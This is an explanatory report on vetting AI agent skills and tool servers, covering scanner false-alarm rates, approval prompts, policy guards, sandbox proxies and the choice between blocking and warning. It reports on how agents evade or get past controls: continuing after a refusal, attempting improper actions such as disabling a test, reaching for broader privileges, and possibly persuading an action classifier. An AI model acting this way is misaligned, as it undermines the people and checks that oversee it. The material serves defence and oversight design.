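Scanners with a language model often detected an attack but did not block it. Across the three models, Cisco's scanner missed malicious skills 200 times, and in 119 of those cases it had reported the harmful behaviour but rated it below high severity. The strict template, which blocks medium findings, might catch some of these, but it would also block more harmless skills. In another 39 cases, the skill's instructions were too long for the scanner to pass to the model.

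The same scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times if it used a language model. On the 129 skills they kept from Liu and colleagues' collection, Cisco's scanner changed its verdict on 16.3% and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. Verdicts changed less often on most other datasets. An attacker whose skill fails one scan may therefore pass by resubmitting it unchanged.

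Good results on one set of skills may not carry over to another. When skill-vetter used Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, it detected 93% of malicious skills in the main test and had the best overall balance of any scanner. With the same model, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had not used before.

Scanners are hard to combine because they rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal (a reputation service), static analysis and SkillSpector on ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three, 81.9% were flagged by only one and just 1.3% by all three. Of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. A company that blocked only skills that two scanners flagged would therefore let many of these through. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA,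 which makes SkillSpector, but these figures are unfavorable to SkillSpector.

*After the Party* compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scan results and flagged any with a definite concern, even one less serious than malice. The language-model scanner found 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. These estimates apply to the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, not to the whole registry.

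There is less evidence on scanners for tool servers, and it mostly concerns vulnerabilities. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that an earlier tool, MCPSafetyScanner, often treated ordinary abilities such as file access as signs of an attack. The paper's own scanner raised no false alarms on a set of benign servers, but it missed types of weakness that its developers had not yet covered. Neither result shows how well a scanner would recognise a server whose owner intends harm.

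### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if almost everything it examines is harmless. Suppose a hypothetical registry has 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. It would flag 90 malicious skills and 495 benign ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

- Of the 100 malicious skills, it flags 90.
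- Of the 9,900 benign skills, it flags 495.
- It therefore flags 585 skills in total, and 90 of them, about 15%, are malicious.

In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

```
share of flagged skills that are malicious = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))
```

The next table keeps the invented registry but uses rates that Yang and colleagues measured. The last two rows use the results with Qwen3.6.

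| Scanner | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Malicious skills missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| Cisco, rules only | 36 | 1,188 | 64 | 3% |
| Cisco with a language model | 95 | 1,762 | 5 | 5% |
| skill-vetter | 93 | 624 | 7 | 13% |

With Cisco's scanner and a language model, about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. Checking all 1,857 flags at ten minutes each would take a person about 310 hours. If only 0.16% of the skills were malicious, as Liu and colleagues found, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

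ClawHub's own rules raised no false alarms on the 591 benign skills in the test, but with so few skills tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, the rules would wrongly flag about 50 skills in the invented registry and correctly flag seven.

The measured false-alarm rates may overstate how often scanners wrongly flag ordinary skills, because the benign sample included the 34 skills that Liu and colleagues had considered malicious. But scanners also flag many skills in practice. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which they had results. If 1% of those skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught every one, only about 2% of its warnings would be about malicious skills. Some of the other warnings may point to real weaknesses, but they would be poor grounds for calling an author malicious.

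Results from large scans fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues found 4,287 candidates in their first stage, but only 3.7% turned out to be malicious. *MalSkills* flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and 400 of those flags (65%) were correct. The other 220 were false positives, roughly 0.15% of all the skills scanned. Nobody checked the skills it didn't flag, so its detection rate in that scan is unknown.

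Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points. In the invented registry, a scanner that detects 90% of malicious skills needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.9% for most of its flags to be correct.

A company that scans only the skills its staff request has far fewer false alarms to review. If the accounts department asked for 25 harmless skills, Cisco's scanner with a language model would flag four or five of them at the measured rate. A person could review those in an afternoon, whether the company blocks them in the meantime or only warns about them.

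### Correcting a wrong decision

A company that relies on a scanner will sometimes block harmless components, so it needs a way to find and reverse those decisions. The reviewer first has to know why somebody blocked the component. DefenseClaw's commands accept a reason, but the one the security team gave for invoice-helper, "security warning", would be little help a month later. A better entry records the version, the evidence and a date for review:

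```
defenseclaw skill block invoice-helper --reason "v2.3 sends totals to outside address; security team, 7 Oct 2026; review 21 Oct"
```

*After the Party* recommends that registries show which version was reviewed, when, and whether a person or a scanner reviewed it. It also recommends keeping "unknown" separate from "clean", so that a failed scan doesn't look like approval. Teams also have to keep the scan results behind a decision long enough to hear appeals. Cisco's built-in policy sets a 90-day limit on audit records, so a team that wants to hear later appeals should export the records to another system.

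An employee or a publisher who thinks a block is wrong should be able to appeal to a person who can examine the component. Running the same scanner again is not enough, because it may repeat its mistake or change its verdict by chance. For clawcall, a reviewer would only have to confirm that the key went to the service that issued it. To appeal, the publishers of the 34 skills that Yang and colleagues later judged benign would have needed to know which version and behaviour led to the removal.

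After a successful appeal in DefenseClaw, the next scan may flag the skill again if the team only unblocks it. Cisco's solution is to put the skill on the allow list, but under the default template all its later versions then skip the scan. If the team has turned that exemption off, the false alarm may come back. The team can keep the allow entry and scan each new version by hand with `defenseclaw skill scan`, but somebody has to remember to do it.

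An expiry date can act as that reminder. Cisco's list entries have no expiry field, so the team has to put the date in the reason and track it elsewhere. Allow entries can safely expire automatically, because the component then goes back through the scan and the worst likely result is that staff lose a tool for a while. A block entry should stay in force until somebody has reviewed it. Otherwise, a malicious skill that the scanner misses could return when the date passed.

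## How well do warnings and approval prompts work?

A company that doesn't trust its scanner enough to block everything it flags can warn people and let them decide. DefenseClaw's default template does this with medium-severity findings. The skill or server can still run, so the protection depends on how a person or the model responds to the warning.

### Four advisory controls

| Control | When it acts | Who decides | What happens if nobody pays attention |
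|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | After the action | Whoever reads the log | Nothing, because the action is already over |
| Warning at installation | Before anyone uses the component | The person installing it | The installation goes ahead |
| Approval prompt | Before an action | The person using the agent | The action waits for an answer |
| Instruction to the model | Throughout the session | The model | The agent can use the component |

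A log could show the accounts department what extract.py did, but only if somebody keeps and reads it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they log or audit the agents' actions. DefenseClaw's observe mode and OpenShell's "audit" setting record forbidden actions without stopping them, so they are of little use to a team if nobody reads the records.

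### How people answer approval prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%, which other researchers still cite. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the difference may not mean that users now approve prompts more often.

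A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. The approval rate also leaves out prompts that never appear because users have turned them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

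A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate language model, decides whether each action may go ahead. The published totals imply these results:

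| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding human approval to auto mode's classifier would have stopped only six more. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for several of its plans, and did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff, but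 missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In its account of those tests, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

Many people don't seem to read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about them. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people may be less careful than they say.

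In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The type they most often approved this way, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how an agent would reach a server like mcp.example.com. The overall figure was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Reviewing the finished code can miss actions the agent took while writing it, such as sending a file to a stranger.

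Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. A company should not expect a briefing on ClawHavoc to make its staff read prompts, although the finding doesn't show that hearing about such problems makes people careless.

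There is also evidence that people approve more of agents' work as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to projects on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per submission fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, though, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule that out. Reviewing code is also slower than answering a prompt, so the finding may not carry over to approval prompts.

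### Letting users set the rules in advance

Letting people decide once for a whole category of actions can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

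One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
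| A model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had to approve everything let through 40.3%. The few "never" rules worked like a block list and stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

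Participants may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, the result gives administrators reason to be wary of setting a doubtful server to "ask" to avoid deciding about it. That postpones the decision and leaves it to someone who may be busy with another task.

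### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

An administrator can also tell the model not to use invoice-helper. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well models follow rules like this. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke company rules in 286 of 300 risky cases when nobody had told them the rules, and in 122 (40.7%) when the rules were in the prompt. The second figure probably overstates how often models disobey, because the researchers withheld facts about each case that the model needed to apply the rules.

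*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a lower rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic has since followed with Sonnet 5.5. It also tested guards, separate models that check each tool call that an agent proposes:

| Setup | Violations in familiar areas of work | Violations in new areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no policy in the prompt | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, policy in the prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% |
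| PolicyGuard-4B, an existing guard | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| A guard trained for the task | 8.2% | 7.9% |

Stating the policy made a very large difference. But an agent with a 14.8% chance of breaking a rule each time a situation encouraged it to would have about an 80% chance of breaking it at least once in ten such situations, if they were independent. With the trained guard, the chance would still be about 58%. PolicyGuard-4B did worse than Sonnet 5 by itself, so moving the check outside the agent doesn't help if the checker is poor. The comparison is rough because the guards judged a fixed set of proposed calls, while the Sonnet results come from the agent's own behaviour.

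A guard of this kind is still a model making a judgment, whereas *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed software checks that refuse any tool call that fails them. In simulated customer service, these checks cut the rate of violations by a factor of 26 for an airline and 4.5 for a shop. Most of the refused calls would have made a change without first asking the customer to confirm it. The airline agent completed more tasks with the checks than without them, and the shop agent's task completion did not change significantly.

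An agent can get more done when software refuses some of its actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can leave the records in a state that the agent can't repair, and the task then fails however well the agent does the rest. A short check of the tool's arguments against the database prevents the change, and the agent can try something else. *SOCpilot* (2026) found a similar benefit when it applied fixed checks to language models' plans for handling security incidents. The checks removed steps that needed prior approval, such as putting a machine back into service, and the plans still covered the necessary tasks.

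These policies are more complicated than "do not use invoice-helper", and a model might well follow such a simple ban more reliably, at least if nothing from SKILL.md is still in its context. Fixed checks are also limited because they catch only what somebody has managed to express in code. Code can easily check whether a customer has confirmed, but it can't easily check the purpose of sending invoice totals "for validation".

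### Refusing first and asking afterwards

After OpenShell's proxy refuses an unlisted destination, OpenShell shows the request to the operator, the person in charge of the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Lets Operators Control Which Network Endpoints an AI Coding Agent Can Reach?* (2026), the operator sees the host, the port and the program that made the request, and can approve or deny it.

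OpenShell also has an optional feature, the policy advisor, which lets the agent propose the rule it wants. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the process:

1. The proxy refuses a request and tells the agent what was missing from the policy.
2. The agent reads a skill that explains how to ask for access, then submits a draft rule with a reason.
3. OpenShell's gateway stores the draft, which has no effect yet.
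4. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it.
5. After an approval, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox and the agent can try again. After a rejection, the agent receives the developer's reason and can stop or propose something narrower.

Unlike a warning, a block works even when nobody is watching. If invoice-helper tries to contact an unknown server at two in the morning, it can't connect until somebody approves the server. A warning would have let the connection through and left a message to be read in the morning. The agent also can't approve its own proposal, and the approver can be someone other than the person impatient to finish the invoices.

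Operators can still approve requests out of habit, and doing so is riskier in OpenShell than in Claude Code. Approving a single command in Claude Code lets that command run. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains that an approval in OpenShell becomes part of the sandbox's policy and survives a restart. Its example is a content delivery network, which hosts files for many unrelated customers. One approval lets the agent fetch anything on that network until somebody removes the rule or recreates the sandbox.

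An operator could undo a block by accident. The security team cut off mcp.example.com by deleting its entry, so the agent's next attempt looks like any other request for an unlisted destination. The operator couldn't tell from the details NVIDIA lists that a colleague had removed the server on purpose that morning. The team should tell everyone who can approve requests which destinations to refuse. If the agent has the policy advisor, whoever refuses the request should say in the reason that the whole server is blocked, because otherwise the agent may submit a narrower request for it.

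The agent's stated reason is also a weak basis for approval, because a malicious skill could easily supply a convincing one. NVIDIA treats the structured rule as the thing being approved and the agent's explanation only as context. Anthropic hid the agent's own messages from auto mode's classifier so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision.

Developers should also check how much a proposed rule allows. The policy advisor can draft rules for a host and port, or for particular web requests, but not for individual MCP tools. If the agent needs only the read_invoice tool, a developer has to write a rule for it by hand.

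### When warnings do work

Research on web browsers gives a more favourable picture. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, and recorded what happened after more than 25 million security warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
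|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The encrypted connection has a problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded at least three-quarters of the malware and fake-site warnings, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A likely reason is that the browser interrupts people only when it detects a possible threat. Claude Code's manual mode shows much the same prompt for harmless and disastrous commands, so the appearance of a prompt doesn't indicate danger.

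People took the warnings about encrypted connections less seriously, which are often false alarms caused by a badly configured website. Staff will also soon learn to ignore installation warnings for skills if 19 of every 20 are wrong, as they would be with Cisco's scanner in the invented registry. A team that wants people to heed a warning has to show it rarely, which may mean sending the less certain findings to a reviewer instead.

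The design of a warning also affects whether people obey it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's warning about problems with encrypted connections in plain language, with examples of what an attacker might steal. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, but most people still didn't understand the threat, so the layout had persuaded them rather than the explanation. Such a layout is useful when the warning is right, but when it is wrong it would steer staff away from harmless skills like clawcall.

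A warning has to tell people something they can judge if they are to make a real decision. "Medium-severity finding" means little to an accountant, but "this skill sends invoice totals to an address outside the company" would prompt them to ask why. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them.

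How well a prompt works also depends on who receives it. The security team can find out who owns an unfamiliar address, which an accountant probably can't, but only the accountant knows whether she asked the agent to pay a particular supplier. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Asking the accountant to confirm a payment therefore has a fair chance of catching a false one, unless she has already answered dozens of prompts that morning.

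## When is a hard block better than a warning?

A hard block stops a malicious skill whatever the user clicks, but it also stops a harmless skill listed by mistake. With a warning, the user can ignore the mistake and keep working. The better choice depends on how likely the skill is to do harm, how bad that harm would be, and how much a mistaken block would disrupt the user's work.

### What a hard block costs

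The most obvious drawback of a hard block is that agents finish less work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents the same 89 tasks with and without security restrictions like those companies use. The strictest policy limited outgoing connections to about 205 domains, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Under this policy, every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%.

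The policy made seven of the tasks impossible by forbidding something they needed. On the other 82, the success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the additional failures ran out of time, and 37% finished with a wrong result. In an accounts department, a wrong result could be more expensive than a timeout, because nobody may notice it until a supplier complains.

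The losses were fairly predictable. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's standard solution under the strictest policy to see whether it still worked. The agents' success rate barely changed on tasks where it did (73.8% to 71.8%), but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the rest. A security team can run a similar test by processing last month's invoices in a sandbox with the proposed block in place. Blocking one skill should normally reduce success less than the policy in this study, which restricted everything the agents did. The study measured only how much the restrictions disrupted the agents' work, not the attacks they would have prevented.

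A badly written rule can make a task impossible. In a simulated shop, *NOMOS* had to enforce a policy that agents identify the customer before doing anything else. One draft rule blocked every tool, including the two that look up customers, until the agent had identified the customer. *NOMOS* detected and repaired this kind of mistake in 4 of 53 draft rules.

Rules can also interrupt a task halfway through. In one of the *NOMOS* airline cases, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. The software blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human colleague and named the rule that had stopped it, so the colleague could see what had happened.

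A narrower restriction can avoid some of these drawbacks. *SkillScope* (2026) compared two ways of restricting skills that do more than their tasks need. Deleting the excessive actions from the skills disrupted many legitimate tasks. Allowing each action only when the current task needed it kept all 249 test tasks working, although 27 of them still triggered an excessive action.

Blocks also create work for the help desk, and some employees won't wait for an answer. If the accounts department loses invoice-helper on the last day of the month, someone may install it on a personal laptop and process the invoices there. The malicious skill then runs outside the company's sandbox and logs. This harm is hard to measure because the company can no longer see the work.

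### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that can't continue should stop and tell somebody, but many keep trying. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they could not finish without outside help, for example because a folder was read-only. In 98.6% of runs, the agent collected enough evidence to know it could not finish, on average after seven or eight steps. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs reached the 80-step limit. In 3.9% of runs, the agent went on to attempt something it should not have, such as disabling a test.

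The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with an improper attempt fell to 0.7%. The tool occasionally made agents give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent asked for help when two retries would have been enough.

Most of these handoffs were useful, but about a third left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. The accounts department might then not know which invoices the agent had paid. The form an agent fills in when it asks for help should therefore have a field for finished work.

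The obstacles in this study were technical faults, which an agent might reasonably expect to fix. Agents seem to respond better when they can tell that a refusal is deliberate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate refused forbidden requests with an error that named the gate. Agents whose assigned route was closed this way always stopped and reported the refusal. Agents tried to do something forbidden in 5 of the 90 gated steps, and the gate blocked them each time. One agent made all five attempts, so the result may depend heavily on the model.

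Repeated failures can lead agents to use more powerful tools than they need, according to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). A block on one component therefore works best when the agent's other permissions are already narrow.

### Explaining the block

A newly blocked server can disappear from Claude Code's list without a message, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users when they introduce a restriction. Otherwise, someone who can't find the server may waste time reinstalling it.

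Agents benefit from an explanation too, but only modestly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare refusal with one that included the unmet requirement. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents found a permitted way to complete 9.1% of the refused actions instead of 5.5%. The task success rate rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Small models may not use the information at all. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same faulty request four times after an error that listed the missing fields.

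What the message should contain depends on whether the agent is supposed to solve the problem. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested errors about a missing permission. Agents that received only the cause ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. When the message named the login tool, they recovered in 53% of trials, compared with 28% for a vague request to reauthorise. For an expired login, the message should therefore name the tool. For a deliberate block, the team wants the agent to stop, so the cause is enough, together with the name of someone to ask:

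```
Company policy blocks mcp.example.com. This is not a fault.
Stop this task, list the invoices you have finished,
and ask the user to contact the security team.
```

The agent can still ignore this message, because only the block itself is enforced. Where the message appears may also matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the error content the same and found that its placement in the conversation affected whether models retried or stopped.

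*KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic failure when a check refuses an agent's request, on the grounds that an agent that learns the reason can adjust its next request. This precaution makes sense for a rule that looks for suspicious patterns in a command, but less so for a block list, because the agent already knows which server it tried to reach.

### Comparing the expected costs

A simple calculation shows when a block is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that a flagged component is malicious, L the loss if it runs, and C the cost of wrongly stopping it. The expected costs are:

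```
allow:  p × L
block:  (1 − p) × C
```

Blocking leads to less expected damage when L / C is greater than (1 − p) / p. In the invented registry used earlier to test scanners, 90 flags were correct and 495 were wrong, so (1 − p) / p is 495 / 90, or 5.5. Even though most of those flags were wrong, blocking is the better choice if a malicious skill would do more than 5.5 times as much damage as a mistaken block.

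For a warning, two more quantities matter. Let h be the share of malicious components that people stop after a warning, and g the share of harmless ones they stop. The expected cost is:

```
warn:   p × (1 − h) × L  +  (1 − p) × g × C
```

If people heed warnings about malicious and harmless components equally often, h equals g, and the loss from warning is (1 − h) times the loss from allowing plus h times the loss from blocking. This weighted average can't be lower than both losses, so a warning can be better than both allowing and blocking only if its reader can tell malicious components from harmless ones.

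The next table applies this to the 585 flagged skills, assuming each mistaken block costs $100. In the first warning column, people stop half of the malicious skills and half of the harmless ones. In the second, they stop 80% of the malicious skills and 30% of the harmless ones.

| Loss per malicious skill | Allow all | Block all | Warn, reader guesses | Warn, reader can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
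| $200 | $18,000 | $49,500 | $33,750 | $18,450 |
| $1,000 | $90,000 | $49,500 | $69,750 | $32,850 |
| $5,000 | $450,000 | $49,500 | $249,750 | $104,850 |

For the reader who can judge, warnings do the least harm overall when L is between about 2 and 19 times C. Below that range, allowing everything does less harm. Above it, a hard block does less harm, because this reader still lets through one malicious skill in five.

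People who answer routine approval prompts are much less discerning. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users refuse about 3% of commands overall. At those rates, a warning is better than a block only when L is less than about 6.2 times C, which is barely above the 5.5 times at which blocking becomes better than allowing. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different groups and concern commands, not skills. But it suggests that such prompts are useful mainly where the company would otherwise allow everything.

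The formulas assume that nobody gets around a block. If one employee in five would run a blocked malicious skill on another machine, the block prevents only 80% of the loss, and the threshold rises from 5.5 to about 6.9. Giving staff an approved replacement lowers C and makes them less tempted to run the blocked skill elsewhere.

The team must also estimate p from the evidence about the component. A detailed report from a researcher who watched invoice-helper send data to a stranger deserves far more weight than an automatic flag. L is often harder to estimate than p, because a leaked bank account number can cause losses for years. When the possible loss is that uncertain and irreversible, the team has good reason to block even if p is low.

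### Between a warning and a permanent block

Before enforcing a block, a team can log the calls it would have stopped. Cisco recommends rolling out DefenseClaw gradually, starting in observe mode, then moving to action mode and adding human approval where needed. Two weeks of observe-mode logs would show the accounts department how many of its ordinary calls the rules would refuse. The rules don't block anything during those weeks, so the team should put any component it already suspects straight onto the block list.

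In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a team can similarly set each inspected endpoint to "audit" or "enforce". The team could test a new rule for one server while enforcing the rules for all the others. Audit applies only to requests within a listed endpoint, so it won't show how a new server would behave.

These modes differ between products, and administrators can easily leave one on by mistake. Microsoft's *apm-policy.yml schema* gives its Agent Package Manager three modes: off, warn and block. In warn mode, the default, the command still reports success, so an automated build continues with a forbidden server. Docker records the active mode with each decision, and whether a user approved or denied the request. This helps a team distinguish a real block from one that Docker only logged.

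The severity thresholds in DefenseClaw's templates are a rough guide to L but say little about p. An API key sent to an outside server is a serious finding whether the server belongs to a thief or to the service that issued the key, as it does with clawcall. A team can improve on the template by having a person estimate p for findings near the threshold.

The reviewer can also be a model. OpenAI describes an auto-review feature for its coding agent Codex, in which a second agent decides whether to allow an action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. The second agent sees a condensed record of the session and the exact request. The feature is meant to replace a tired user with a more discerning reviewer, and it works to the extent that the second agent can tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

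A temporary block followed promptly by a review is often the best option. Suppose each of the 585 flagged skills takes ten minutes and $10 to review, and the delay costs $20 for each harmless one. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the total is $15,750, which is less than every figure in the table above. But if the reviewer releases one in ten malicious skills and each does $5,000 of damage, the total rises to $60,750, and a permanent block is again cheaper. Skills that could do more damage therefore need a more careful review.

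In an example for DefenseClaw, Cisco temporarily disables a skill with the reason "under investigation". Quarantine would be safer for invoice-helper, and the team could restore the files after the review.

There is little direct evidence comparing hard blocks with warnings. *POLAR* (2026) used the same safety check to refuse a call, ask for consent or write a log entry. In one airline test with a small model, average task success was 0.351 without the check and 0.462 when the check refused calls. The paper leaves out its comparison of the three responses because the archived results conflicted with its table.

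### How Mozilla blocks Firefox add-ons

Mozilla has long faced the same choice with Firefox extensions. Under its *Add-ons Blocking Process*, Mozilla weighs the risk against the user's choice to install the software, the software's usefulness and the developer's freedom to distribute it. This is similar to comparing pL with (1 − p)C, but without the numbers. If the answer is unclear, Mozilla chooses security.

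Mozilla reserves hard blocks, which users can't override, for add-ons that appear to break its rules on purpose, contain critical security flaws, compromise privacy or seriously bypass the user's consent. If only some versions have the problem, Mozilla may block just those versions. It may also contact a developer who could fix the problem, who must then answer within three days. When the violation looks intentional or is severe enough, Mozilla usually blocks the add-on before contacting the developer.

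According to an older Mozilla help page, hard blocks are for malicious add-ons, and soft blocks are for add-ons that cause problems but aren't malicious. A soft block turns the add-on off, but the user can turn it back on. In its requirements for a newer version of this feature, Mozilla also planned to refuse new installations with an explanation and to update soft-blocked add-ons automatically to an approved version. If an add-on is on both lists, the hard block applies.

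Unlike a warning, a soft block keeps the component off until someone turns it back on. An agent client could copy this design and ask for a written reason before lifting the block, so that the security team can review exceptions. Only a person, not the agent, should be able to lift it.

Firefox also has a partial block. Since version 115, Mozilla has been able to keep some extensions off particular websites when it suspects an attack on those sites, while the extensions still work elsewhere. Firefox shows a notice, and users can change the setting for each extension. The equivalent for an agent is a network rule that blocks its access to a bank's website but allows its other connections.

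### The decision for the accounts department

Suppose the security team now has more detail about its three components. A researcher has seen invoice-helper and mcp.example.com send data to the same unknown address. The warning about ledger-server concerns a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and its developer has promised a corrected version by tomorrow. The team makes these rough estimates for one day:

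| Component | Chance of harm | Loss | Cost of a mistaken block | Expected cost if allowed | Expected cost if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-helper | 30% | $50,000 | $400 | $15,000 | $280 |
| mcp.example.com | 30% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $700 |
| ledger-server | 1% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $990 |

The team should hard-block invoice-helper. Staff can type in a day's invoices by hand, but a changed account number could divert a large payment. Given these losses, blocking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.8%, so it is still the right choice even if the 30% estimate is much too high. A warning would add little because the accountant could not judge whether to heed it.

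The team should also hard-block mcp.example.com, where the threshold is 4.8%. Blocking only some of the server's functions wouldn't be enough, because the suspicion is about its operator. If a payment is in progress when the team is ready to reload the network rules, it may be worth waiting a minute for the bank's confirmation, as long as the server isn't visibly sending out data.

For ledger-server, a full block would probably do more harm than it prevents. The team can let the server run until tomorrow with less access, for example by removing the outside accounting service from the network policy if nothing else needs it. Once the corrected version is out, the team should allow that version and block the old one, as Mozilla does with add-ons. If someone starts exploiting the flaw before then, the 1% estimate no longer holds and the team should stop the server immediately.
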